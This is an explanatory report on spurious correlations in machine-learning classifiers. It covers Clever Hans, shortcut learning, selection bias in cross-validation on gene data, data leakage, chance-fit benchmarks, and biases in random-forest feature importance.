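# Spurious correlations in high-dimensional classifiers, and how to validate learned attributes

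## What makes a feature spurious, and what counts as a learned attribute

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as scans into "disease" or "no disease" and photographs into "waterbird" or "landbird". In machine learning, an algorithm builds the classifier by finding patterns in labelled examples that help to reproduce the labels. Some of these patterns relate to what the labels mean, but others come from a background, a piece of hospital equipment or a coincidence in the sample. Researchers call the second kind spurious correlations, and a classifier that relies on them can still be right most of the time. They are hard to rule out when each case has thousands of measurements, as in genetics, imaging and text.

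Psychologists met the same problem with Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to sums, dates and spelling questions with a hoof. Thirteen people looked for signals from the questioner and signed a report that they had found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time. As Pfungst recounts in *Clever Hans*, the horse read number cards correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. In another test, two experimenters each whispered a number in the horse's ear and asked for the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right when each man knew only his own number, and 29 of 31 when they knew the sum. With large blinders on, he got 89% right when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners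 made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests had the same result.

Hans's trick came to light only when the questioner's movement no longer matched the right answer. New questions and new questioners had not exposed it, because the people who got answers out of Hans all made the same movement.

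### Classifiers and what people find in them

A *feature* is one measured input to a classifier, such as a gene's expression level (how active the gene is), a pixel or a word count. The *label* is the category the classifier should output. Developers usually split their labelled cases at random into a *training set*, which they use to fit the classifier, and a *test set*, which they use to measure its accuracy. A feature and a label are *correlated* when knowing the feature changes the probability of the label, so that P(label | feature) differs from P(label).

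A *random forest* is a classifier made of many decision trees, often hundreds. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about single features ("is this gene's activity above 3.1?"), and the answers lead each case to a label. At each branching, the algorithm picks the question that best separates the labels among the training cases that reached it. To make the trees differ, the algorithm grows each one on a random resample of the training cases and considers only a small random subset of the features at each branching. The forest then assigns each case the label that the most trees predict.

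A *neural network* passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting numbers are the network's *activations*, and those of the last layer give a score for each label. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many passes through the training set, to lower the error. Nobody chooses what the middle layers compute, so a network can learn to detect edges or textures from pixels even though no one measured them.

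A *learned attribute* is anything that people who inspect a trained model claim it has picked out. Often it is just an input that ranks high by *importance score*, which measures how much a model's predictions or accuracy depend on a feature. Analysts sort the features by this score and read the top of the list, but the top features can be misleading. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) mentions models of product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing that prioritized production speed, which was irrelevant, over the forces applied to the metal.

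Other learned attributes are named properties that the model predicts. For example, the celebrity photographs in CelebA are labelled by hair colour, and a network trained on those labels has an output called "blond". But women make up 95% of the blond people in CelebA, and models trained to classify hair colour tend to infer and use gender as well, as Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*.

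An attribute can also sit inside the network, as a single unit or as a *direction*, a weighted mix of many units' activations. To find a direction for "striped", a researcher collects activations on striped and plain pictures and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two sets apart. The probe's weights are the direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that such probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. To show how common this is, the study compares them with probes deliberately trained on those accompanying features.

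### Chance correlations and systematic ones

A *core feature* is one that the correct label depends on, given what the task means. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the label in the data, but the correct label does not depend on it. A *shortcut* is a spurious feature that a trained model uses to make predictions. The tests that can detect a spurious feature depend on how it became correlated with the label.

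A hypothetical hospital has two scanners, A and B, and a disease classifier whose features include the scanner type. The training set has 20 patients, 10 ill and 10 healthy. Scanner B imaged 8 of the ill patients and 2 of the healthy ones. The rule "B means ill, A means healthy" is therefore right for 16 of the 20 patients, or 80%.

Suppose that staff send each patient to whichever scanner is free. The match is then a *chance correlation*, one that exists only in the sample at hand. Among the next thousand patients at the same hospital about half of the ill and half of the healthy will go through B, and the rule will be right about half the time. (For any one irrelevant feature of this kind, a match at least this good has a probability of about 6 in 1,000, which sounds safe until there are thousands of features to pick from.)

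Suppose instead that B is a portable machine for patients who cannot walk, and that 80% of the ill but only 20% of the healthy are scanned on it. The training set looks the same as before, but the next thousand patients now follow the same pattern, so the rule scores 80% on them too. This is a *systematic correlation*, which persists in new data from the same source but can fail in data from elsewhere. At a hospital that owns only portable scanners, the rule labels everyone ill. At a hospital that uses B for routine check-ups, where the proportions are reversed, the rule is right 20% of the time.

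A *same-source test set*, meaning held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, thus exposes the coincidence but not the problem with the portable scanner. Even the coincidence can go undetected if the test set is tiny, or if developers try many models and keep the one that happens to score best on it. Exposing the scanner problem requires a *shifted test set*, in which the suspected correlation is absent, weaker or reversed.

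Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and demonstrate it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with that layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer. Three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network had learned. The same failure occurred in practice with pneumonia detectors that relied on a hospital's metal marker in the X-ray.

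*Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes two origins of systematic correlations. *World-induced* correlations exist before anyone collects data. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a watery background predicts "waterbird" even in an unbiased collection of photographs. *Sampling-induced* correlations come from how the data was collected. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the label in that dataset, though it has nothing to do with birds. In this survey, "sampling-induced" refers to biased collection, not random sampling error, which the survey explicitly assumes away. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, counts both selection bias and random sampling noise as origins.

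More careful data collection can remove the signatures, but it won't separate ducks from ponds unless the dataset misrepresents where ducks are usually found. Simply collecting more data doesn't help with either kind of correlation. Geirhos and colleagues observe that large real-world datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### The dispute over "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal but arises by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Machine-learning researchers have mostly moved away from this usage. In an expanded version of their study, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 (4%) framed spuriousness in causal terms. Papers could fall into more than one category. 44% treated a correlation as spurious because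 it would not generalize to other data, 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, 28% because using it would do harm, and 18% because a person would not use it.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. The height of the tides is correlated with how bright the night is, because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing the tides would not change the brightness, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But the correlation is stable, so someone could predict the tides fairly well from night-time light. Asking for human-like correlations makes sense if doctors have to trust a system, but much less sense if the aim is to outperform them.

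Stability across settings, the most popular criterion, has a tidy formal version. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits an input x into a core part c and a spurious part s such that

P_train(c | y) = P_test(c | y), but P_train(s | y) ≠ P_test(s | y),

where y is the label. In the scanner example, the probability of B given illness is 0.8 at the first hospital and 1 at the hospital with only portable machines. The trouble is that the definition says nothing until someone names the test data. Bell and Wang point out that every correlation fails in *some* possible dataset, so a demand for complete generality would make all of them spurious, and that papers rarely specify which settings they have in mind.

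For language, *Competency Problems* (Gardner et al., 2021) comes close to accepting that result. It treats all simple correlations between a single input feature and the label as spurious in complex language-understanding tasks, arguing that no single word should shift the odds of any label because meaning depends on how words combine. In response, *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can be correlated with the label even if changing it would leave the label the same, and uncorrelated even if changing it would change the label. For example, the word "not" could be equally common in good and bad film reviews, though inserting it reverses the verdict. Since nearly every input feature has some correlation with the label, Eisenstein concludes that domain knowledge is needed to tell which correlations are a threat.

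For that reason, the rest of this report uses "spurious" in the sense given above, for a feature that is correlated with the label when the correct label does not depend on it. Failure in other settings is then evidence that a feature is spurious, and whether the feature causes harm is a separate question. The definition also does not depend on the strength of the correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts* makes this point against Ye and colleagues, whose formal definition requires the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label, even though a spurious correlation can be perfect. The definition used here does require someone to specify the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be a core feature and the bird's plumage a spurious one.

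### Four questions about a learned attribute

"Is this attribute genuine?" can mean any of the following:

1. Is its association with the label more than chance?
2. Does the association hold where people collect the data differently?
3. Does the model use the attribute?
4. Does the attribute represent the property in its name?

Data alone can settle the questions about chance and about other settings, but whether a classifier uses an attribute is a fact about the model. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, starts from all the attributes correlated with a label in the training data, then looks for the subset that the trained classifier uses, which may be much smaller. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw a similar distinction among a system's internal states, separating those that carry information, those that carry it in a format later stages could read,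 and those that actually affect what the system does. A probe that reads "striped" off a layer shows that the information is there and readable, but the rest of the network may not use it. Harding's criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, therefore requires that the system use the information to perform the task. Pfungst's fourteen taps were evidence of use, because the answer changed when he changed the cue.

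A network can use an attribute that researchers have misnamed. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker and colleagues note that if correlation were enough for representation, such a cell would represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture all at once. One proposed way to narrow this down is to ask whether the state could be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion alongside information and use. Suppose a network's internal state for "same facial expression" switches on for two different expressions, and the network then outputs the wrong label. The false state helps to explain the mistake. *Representation in large language models* omits this criterion, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation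 explains anything by itself.

Naming a learned attribute commits us to saying which cases would count as errors. Suppose a classifier trained on CelebA labels a dark-haired woman "blond". Either the output tracks hair color and is wrong in this case, or it was partly tracking gender all along and the name is wrong. Measuring accuracy on more CelebA photographs would not show which explanation is correct.

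## Chance correlations when features outnumber samples

In the scanner example, an irrelevant feature had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of matching the labels as well as the scanner type did. If the hospital records 10,000 irrelevant features, about 60 of them will match that well. Gene studies often have many more features than samples. A microarray chip measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, but a typical study in the early 2000s had microarray data on only 10 to 100 tissue samples.

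### The best of many noise features

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and a yes-or-no label can be coded as 1 or 0. A feature unrelated to the label has a true correlation of 0, but in a sample of n cases its r will typically differ from 0 by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 cases.

The probability that a noise feature's r is further from 0 than some value x falls off roughly as exp(−nx²/2). Among p independent noise features, the number beyond x is therefore about p × exp(−nx²/2), and the largest correlation should lie near the x where this number drops to one. Solving for x gives

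largest |r| ≈ √(2 ln p / n).

With n = 100 and p = 10,000, the formula gives √(18.4/100), or 0.43. This somewhat overstates the maximum, especially for small n, because the exponential overestimates the tail of the normal distribution and because r, unlike a normal variable, cannot exceed 1. For normally distributed data, the exact median of the maximum is 0.39. The best of 10,000 meaningless features will therefore usually reach a correlation of about 0.4.

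The number of features enters the formula through a logarithm, so the maximum grows slowly. Going from 10,000 features to 100 million raises the formula's value only from 0.43 to 0.61. For the same reason, discarding features does little to lower the maximum. Halving it requires either 400 cases instead of 100 or 10 features instead of 10,000.

Ordinary significance tests don't help unless they allow for the number of features. With 100 cases, a 5% test flags any correlation beyond about ±0.2, because noise would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. About 500 of the 10,000 noise features will pass. If the data also contained 20 relevant features and all of them passed, noise would still make up 96% of the features that pass.

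Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, simulated the effect. They generated 60 cases of 800 independent normal variables, treated one variable as the target and recorded its largest correlation with any of the others. They ran this 1,000 times, then did the same with 6,400 variables, and the maximum rose. (The formula gives 0.47 and 0.54 for these settings, and the exact medians are about 0.42 and 0.48.)

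Fan and colleagues also looked for the weighted combination of four variables that best matched the target, and its correlation was much higher. In a rough calculation with 6,400 variables, the best single variable explains about 23% of the target's variance (0.48 squared), the next explains about 23% of what is left, and so on. After four rounds about 35% of the variance remains, so the combination has a correlation of about 0.8 with a target that is unrelated to all four variables. Searching every possible set of four would do at least as well. They point out that if the target were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, an analyst could not distinguish that gene from four scientifically irrelevant genes with similar predictive power.

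Selecting features by how well they fit the data also makes the error bars too small. To judge whether a feature's weight could be due to chance, analysts estimate the residual variance, the variation that the model leaves unexplained. The standard estimate divides the sum of the squared residuals by n − s, where s is the number of features in the model. This works if the features were chosen in advance. With 60 cases, four irrelevant features would then absorb about 4/60 of the variation, and dividing by 56 instead of 60 corrects for this. But the four best of 6,400 irrelevant features absorb about 65%. If the true residual variance is 1, the estimate is then about 0.38, and standard errors shrink to about 60% of their proper size. As a result, features that happened to fit the noise look highly significant. A partial remedy, refitted cross-validation, is to select the features on one half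 of the cases and estimate the variance on the other.

### Noise accumulation and incidental endogeneity

Using all the features avoids having to choose among them, but it introduces another source of error. A classifier has to estimate something about each feature, such as its average in each class, and each estimate is slightly off. With thousands of features, these small errors add up and can outweigh the signal, an effect called *noise accumulation*.

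Fan and colleagues use an example with two classes of 100 cases each and 1,000 features. Ten features differ between the classes, by three standard deviations, and the other 990 are noise. They plotted the cases along the two directions in which the data varied most. The classes separated well with only the first two features. They still did with the first 40, because the ten useful features made up for the 30 useless ones. By 200 features, the accumulated noise outweighed what the useful features added.

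A classifier can tolerate more useless features when the useful ones are stronger. If the class averages differ by three standard deviations on each useful feature, a simple rule that assigns each case to the nearer average would make almost no mistakes, even with all 1,000 features. If they differ by half a standard deviation, the same rule would be right about 78% of the time with the ten useful features and about 60% of the time with all 1,000. This is a good reason to select features, but choosing the best of thousands again risks picking ones that correlate with the class only by chance.

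Some of the surplus features also have real correlations with the label. Statisticians model a response as the contribution of the relevant features plus noise, and most selection methods assume that no feature is correlated with this noise. The more features researchers collect, the less likely this assumption is to hold. Fan and colleagues call its failure *incidental endogeneity*, which is systematic, whereas a spurious correlation arises by chance. They compare a spurious correlation to finding two unrelated people in a big city who look alike, and incidental endogeneity to bumping into an acquaintance there.

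Their evidence comes from 148 prostate-cancer samples in two public databases. They tried to predict the activity of one gene, DDR1, from the other 12,718 using the lasso, a regression method that penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to zero. The lasso kept 37 genes. They then refitted the model on those 37 and correlated every gene with the residuals. For comparison, they shuffled the samples in the gene data so that any correlation with the residuals would be due to chance. The real data had more large correlations than the shuffled data.

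So chance does not explain all of the leftover correlation, but the comparison doesn't show what explains the rest. The lasso may have missed some relevant genes, or pooling samples from different sources may have introduced shared measurement errors. In either case, collecting more samples of the same kind would not guarantee that the method finds the right genes.

### Selecting features before cross-validating

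When cases are scarce, developers are reluctant to set many aside for testing. They often use *cross-validation* instead, which divides the cases into groups called folds, commonly ten. The developer trains the classifier on nine folds, tests it on the tenth, repeats this until every fold has served as the test, and averages the errors. This gives a fair estimate as long as the held-out fold has had no influence on the classifier. With thousands of features, it is easy to break that condition:

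1. Rank all the features by their correlation with the label, using every case, and keep the best ones.
2. Divide the cases into folds.
3. Train and test a classifier in the usual rotation, using only the features from step 1.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman) describes a simulation with 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 predictors unrelated to the classes, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. The simulation first selects the 100 predictors most correlated with the labels, then classifies each held-out sample by its nearest neighbour. Over 50 runs, the cross-validated error averages 3%. In a version from Hastie's 2005 lecture slides, the analyst keeps 200 of 20,000 genes, and the estimated error can be zero.

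The procedure uses the held-out labels to choose the features, which is easy to miss because the classifier in step 3 never trains on the held-out fold. A noise feature makes the top 100 because it happens to match the labels across all 50 samples, including those later used for testing. As the Stanford course page *K-fold cross-validation* explains, the selected features therefore have some correlation with the labels in every fold.

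The correct procedure uses the same steps in a different order:

1. Divide the cases into folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Rank and select the features using only the remaining folds, and train the classifier on them.
3. Test it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each fold, starting the selection afresh every time, and average the errors.

On pure noise this gives about 50%, as it should. Each round may choose different features, so the result is an estimate of how well the whole recipe works, selection included, and does not vouch for any particular list. (Filtering without the labels, for instance by dropping genes whose activity barely varies, does not cause this problem and can come first.)

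Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured selection bias on two well-known datasets. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues) and 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 samples of two types of leukaemia and 7,129 genes. Other researchers had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify these samples with few or no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan repeated one such analysis, which adds genes one at a time to a linear classifier. When they selected the genes outside the cross-validation, three genes gave an error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data, but the error rose to about 15% and 5% when they repeated the selection inside each fold.

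They then shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so that the genes carried no information about them. This time they used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and selected genes by repeatedly discarding those with the smallest weights. When the genes were selected before cross-validation, the error was close to zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight. Repeating the selection within each training fold gave an error of 40% to 45%. Useless genes should give an error below 50% when the classes are unequal, since guessing "tumour" and "normal" in their actual proportions would be wrong about 46% of the time.

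The bias was 5 to 9 percentage points when the genes carried a strong signal, and it accounted for nearly all the apparent accuracy when they carried none. The uncorrected accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

Selecting genes also did little to improve accuracy. As Ambroise and McLachlan discarded genes, the support vector machine's corrected error stayed roughly level until about 64 remained, then rose sharply. Most of the genes were unnecessary, but keeping them did little to raise this classifier's error. The selected sets were also unstable. Ambroise and McLachlan say that repeating the selection on part of the data will generally yield a set that shares at most a few genes with the original. This was an early hint that quite different gene sets can predict about equally well.

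Correct estimates of accuracy are often disappointing. *A Case Study* describes a researcher who had 75 samples from each of two classes, about 10,000 predictors, and a target of 80% accuracy. The researcher used a random forest and a penalized regression, both of which select features during training, so cross-validation covered the selection too. After a broad search over settings, the best accuracy was just under 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone in that position might understandably be tempted to rank the predictors first and try again.

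### How common leakage is

Using test cases to choose features is one form of *data leakage*. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), define leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the target that arises from how researchers collect, sample or pre-process the data. Another form occurs when records of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets.

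In 2006, four years after Ambroise and McLachlan's study, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* noted that a fairly large number of publications still had the selection bias, even though the bias was well known by then.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 survey found 20 papers, from 17 fields, that documented such errors in their own fields. All 20 reported leakage, and together they identified 329 affected studies. By May 2024, the list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies. In some of these studies, leakage had led to wildly overoptimistic conclusions.

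These totals are not rates. They cover every kind of leakage and depend on which fields researchers have checked. Most of the 30 fields are medical, which Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to medical researchers' greater effort in reviewing earlier work. Reviewers who read only the papers also miss errors that are visible only in the code. In their essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate and say that in many fields, systematic checks find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

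### The best fit that noise could give

Cross-validation with the selection inside shows whether a recipe predicts. Researchers can also compare the fit they obtained with the best fit that noise would have allowed. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, define the *maximum spurious correlation* for this purpose. For a model that uses s of p features, it is

R(s, p) = the largest correlation between a pure-noise response and any weighted sum of any s features.

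The highest correlation that arises by chance varies from sample to sample, so the benchmark is a distribution. It depends on the sample size n, the number of selected features s, the total number of features p, and the correlations among the features. To estimate it, the analyst keeps the real feature table, replaces the response with random numbers, and searches for the s features and weights that fit these numbers best. The analyst repeats this many times with new random numbers and takes the 95th percentile of the resulting correlations. If the real model's correlation with the real response is no higher than that, Fan, Shao and Zhou call the finding a *spurious discovery*.

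Gene data from 90 people in the HapMap project, an international survey of human genetic variation, show why a benchmark is needed. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. The lasso selected 25 of them, and after refitting, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. On its own, this correlation is no evidence that any of the 25 genes matters, because selecting from pure noise could produce a higher one. If the measurements were independent noise, the best one would explain about 19% of the variance, and 25 rounds of picking the best remaining one would leave less than 1% unexplained, for a correlation above 0.99. The proper benchmark will differ from this rough figure because real genes are correlated with one another, although in simulations by Fan and colleagues, such correlations did not change the distribution of chance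 correlations much.

For yes-or-no labels, *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (Fan and Zhou, 2015) replaces the correlation with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed labels are under the fitted model and under a model with no features. Fan and Zhou applied it to 246 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and 10,707 genes. The label recorded whether a patient had survived for three years without a relapse or similar event. The lasso, with its penalty tuned by ten-fold cross-validation, selected 40 genes, which fitted the labels no better than the best-fitting 40 genes would fit labels unrelated to any gene. When Fan and Zhou raised the penalty to keep fewer genes, the largest model that fitted better than this chance benchmark had 17.

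The comparison puts the lasso at a disadvantage, because the benchmark is the best fit that noise can achieve, while the lasso's penalty keeps it from picking the best-fitting set of genes. However, the benchmark can also be too low. No computer can try every set of 40 genes out of 10,707, so Fan and Zhou use an approximate search, which can miss the best noise fit.

A set of features that falls short of the benchmark may still contain relevant ones. Fan, Shao and Zhou note that a test can correctly reject the hypothesis that no feature matters even when the selected set fits no better than noise, in which case researchers need more samples or a better selection method. A set that beats the benchmark may include irrelevant features, so researchers need to test features individually to identify them, using methods such as permutation tests and knockoffs (synthetic copies of the features).

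The benchmark also does not protect against systematic correlations. The portable scanner's correlation with illness is 0.6. With 20 patients and 10,000 noise features, some noise features would correlate with illness more strongly than that. With 1,000 patients, the strongest noise correlation would be only about 0.13, so the scanner would easily pass.

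## How random forests take up irrelevant features

A random forest selects features as it trains, since each split uses whichever candidate feature separates the labels best. With thousands of features, this selection doesn't keep irrelevant ones out. Most splits in a forest can use irrelevant features while its predictions stay accurate. The way the algorithm builds the trees explains both the irrelevant splits and the accuracy.

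Each tree is trained on a *bootstrap sample*, which the algorithm makes by drawing n cases with replacement from the n training cases. The sample contains about 63% of the distinct cases, some of them more than once, and the other 37% or so are *out-of-bag* for that tree. At each branching, or *node*, the algorithm considers a random subset of the features, called the *candidates*. The number of candidates is commonly set to the square root of the total number of features. Splitting continues until each group contains only one class or is very small.

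The best split leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, and the usual measure of mixing is *Gini impurity*. For two labels, it equals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of the node's cases with the first label. A node with 5 ill and 5 healthy patients has an impurity of 0.5. Splitting it into one group with 4 ill and 1 healthy and another with 1 ill and 4 healthy lowers the impurity to 0.32. If the response is a number rather than a label, the algorithm uses variance instead of Gini impurity and averages the trees' predictions.

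### Most splits fall on noise

Suppose a study measures 10,000 genes in 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, and only 10 of the genes are relevant. If the algorithm considers 100 randomly chosen genes at each node, each gene has a 1% chance of being a candidate, so the probability that none of the 10 relevant genes is a candidate is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. When none is, the algorithm splits on the irrelevant gene that best separates the ill patients from the healthy ones at that node. In a forest of 500 trees, only about 48 trees have a relevant candidate at their first split.

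When a relevant gene is among the candidates near the top of a tree, it is usually chosen for the split. Among 100 patients, the best of 100 noise genes typically has a correlation of about 0.27 with the label, well below that of a relevant gene with a correlation of 0.5. Nodes further down hold fewer patients, so a noise gene is more likely to separate the ill from the healthy by chance. In a node with 5 ill and 5 healthy patients, a noise gene has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly, because there are 252 ways to choose which five patients have the highest values, and two of those put all the ill patients on one side. With 100 noise candidates, at least one separates them perfectly 55% of the time. In a node with three of each, this is almost certain, and a relevant gene can then do no better than tie. Trees that grow until their groups are pure make many of their splits in nodes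 this small.

Testing more candidate genes at each node helps only partly. With 1,000 candidates per node, about 65% of nodes have a relevant one, but ten times as many noise genes as before could be chosen instead, and the trees become more alike.

A random forest can remain accurate despite splits on noise genes because its trees vote. A split on a noise gene sends a new patient left or right regardless of the diagnosis. Different trees use different noise genes, so these random effects largely cancel, while splits on relevant genes tend to shift the prediction in the same direction in every tree. If 500 trees were each right 55% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right nearly 99% of the time. Real trees are trained on the same patients, so their errors overlap and the gain is smaller.

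Voting does less to correct the list of features the forest used. Of the 9,990 noise genes, the one most correlated with the label will have a correlation of about 0.39 in this sample. Every bootstrap sample comes from the same 100 patients, so that gene helps separate the classes in many trees, and growing more trees doesn't remove the chance correlation.

### Impurity importance

*Impurity importance* (or Gini importance) is the quickest importance score to compute. It weights the impurity decrease from each split on a feature by the number of cases in the node, adds up the weighted decreases in each tree, and averages the totals over the trees. The score uses the same training cases that determined the splits, and a split never raises the average impurity. Every split on a noise feature therefore adds to that feature's score.

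Impurity importance is also biased towards features that offer many possible splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, generated 120 cases with a random yes-or-no label and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories.

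This is the problem of the best of many noise features again, but inside a single feature. Two categories allow one split, 120 distinct values allow 119, and there are 524,287 ways to divide 20 categories into two groups. The best of many meaningless splits looks better than a single meaningless split. A patient's postcode would thus tend to outrank the scanner type even if neither mattered. (The bias matters less when all the features are of one kind, such as gene-expression levels.)

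Strobl and colleagues removed the bias by using trees that use a statistical test to choose a feature before looking for where to split it. This worked only when each tree was trained on a subsample drawn without replacement. With bootstrap samples, the trees were still biased toward features with more categories. Nembrini, König and Wright later corrected impurity importance in *The revival of the Gini importance?* (2018). Their version doesn't depend on the number of categories and is almost as fast to compute as the original.

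### Null features that outrank the relevant ones

None of these corrections helps when an irrelevant feature is correlated with relevant ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, demonstrate this with only five features and 1,000 cases. The response is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 1, like each of the features. X₃, X₄ and X₅ are *null features*, which carry no information about the response beyond what the other features carry. Each has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, with X₂ and with the other null features.

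If X₁ and X₂ also have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, impurity importance correctly ranks them first. If their correlation is only 0.5, all three null features outrank them on average over 1,000 simulated datasets.

This happens because X₃ has a stronger correlation with Y than X₁ does. The covariance of X₁ with Y is 1 for its own contribution plus 0.5 for its overlap with X₂, or 1.5. The covariance of X₃ with Y is 0.8 + 0.8, or 1.6, because X₃ overlaps strongly with both relevant features. Dividing by the standard deviation of Y, which is 2, gives correlations of 0.75 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₃. X₃ is therefore the better single predictor, and a tree's first split considers each feature on its own. In general, if two equally weighted relevant features have a correlation of a with each other and c with a null feature, the null feature has the stronger correlation with Y whenever 2c > 1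 + a. This condition doesn't depend on sample size, so collecting more data of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

Later splits partly compensate. After a tree splits on X₃, X₁ and X₂ can still help separate the remaining cases. But each split takes account only of the features already used in the same branch. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated twelve features, of which the first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another. The fourth had no effect on the response, but its covariance with the response was 10.8 because it was correlated with three features that did have effects. An uncorrelated feature with a large effect had an absolute covariance of only 5. When the algorithm had several candidates to choose from, it used the fourth feature for first splits more often than the uncorrelated one. Over all splits,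 correlated features lost most, but not all, of this advantage.

Fröhlich and colleagues change the training to deal with this. Before evaluating a split on a feature, their algorithm reweights the cases in the node so that the feature is no longer correlated with the others. Each case gets the weight

w = P(feature's value) / P(feature's value | values of the other features),

so that unusual combinations count for more. Take two yes-or-no features that agree in 80% of cases, and a label that always equals the first. Without weights, the label is "yes" in 80% of the cases where the second feature is "yes" and in 20% of those where it is "no". The formula gives the agreeing cases a weight of 0.625 and the disagreeing ones a weight of 2.5. Both percentages then become 50%, and a split on the second feature gains nothing.

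Weighting reduces the effective sample size because a few heavily weighted cases dominate. In this example, 100 weighted cases are worth about 64 unweighted ones, and stronger correlations would reduce that number further. The method therefore caps the weights, which makes the predictions more accurate but the importance scores less clean.

In one simulation with 100 features, two relevant features had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with a null feature. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the relevant features rank above all the rest. The ordinary forest scored 0.417 with both 500 and 5,000 cases, the same as a ranking with a null feature first and the relevant ones second and third. With 5,000 cases, local weighting raised the score to 0.999 for features with three possible values, but only to 0.656 for continuous ones. With 500 cases and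 three-valued features, local weighting made no difference.

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the problem. With 5,000 cases and three-valued features, the ordinary and weighted forests both explained 90% of the variance in such a test set. When Fröhlich and colleagues generated test data with independent features, the ordinary forest explained 60% and the weighted one 79%.

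### Permutation importance and impossible cases

*Permutation importance* avoids crediting a feature for fitting the training cases. It takes each tree's out-of-bag cases, shuffles one feature's values among them, and records how much accuracy falls:

importance = accuracy on out-of-bag cases − accuracy after shuffling the feature,

averaged over the trees. A useless feature should score about zero, and in Strobl and colleagues' 2007 simulation the average was indeed close to zero for all five noise features. The scores varied much more from run to run for the feature with 20 categories, however, so in a single analysis it could look important by luck. How high a score luck can produce is a question for procedures such as Boruta, Vita and knockoffs.

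Correlated features cause trouble here too, because shuffling a feature breaks its links with all the other features as well as with the label. The shuffled dataset may then contain impossible cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. No training case resembles these, so the model has to extrapolate, a problem also described in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). Part of the lost accuracy therefore reflects the model's arbitrary predictions for impossible people.

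Borgonovo and colleagues measured the effect on 2,000 simulated cases with ten features. Two of the features had equal weights in the response and a correlation of 0.9. Because either one can largely replace the other, a shuffle that preserves this correlation should give each a score of about 0.03, compared with 0.17 if they were independent. Unrestricted shuffling gave scores near 0.17 for a linear model and a neural network, and even higher scores for a random forest.

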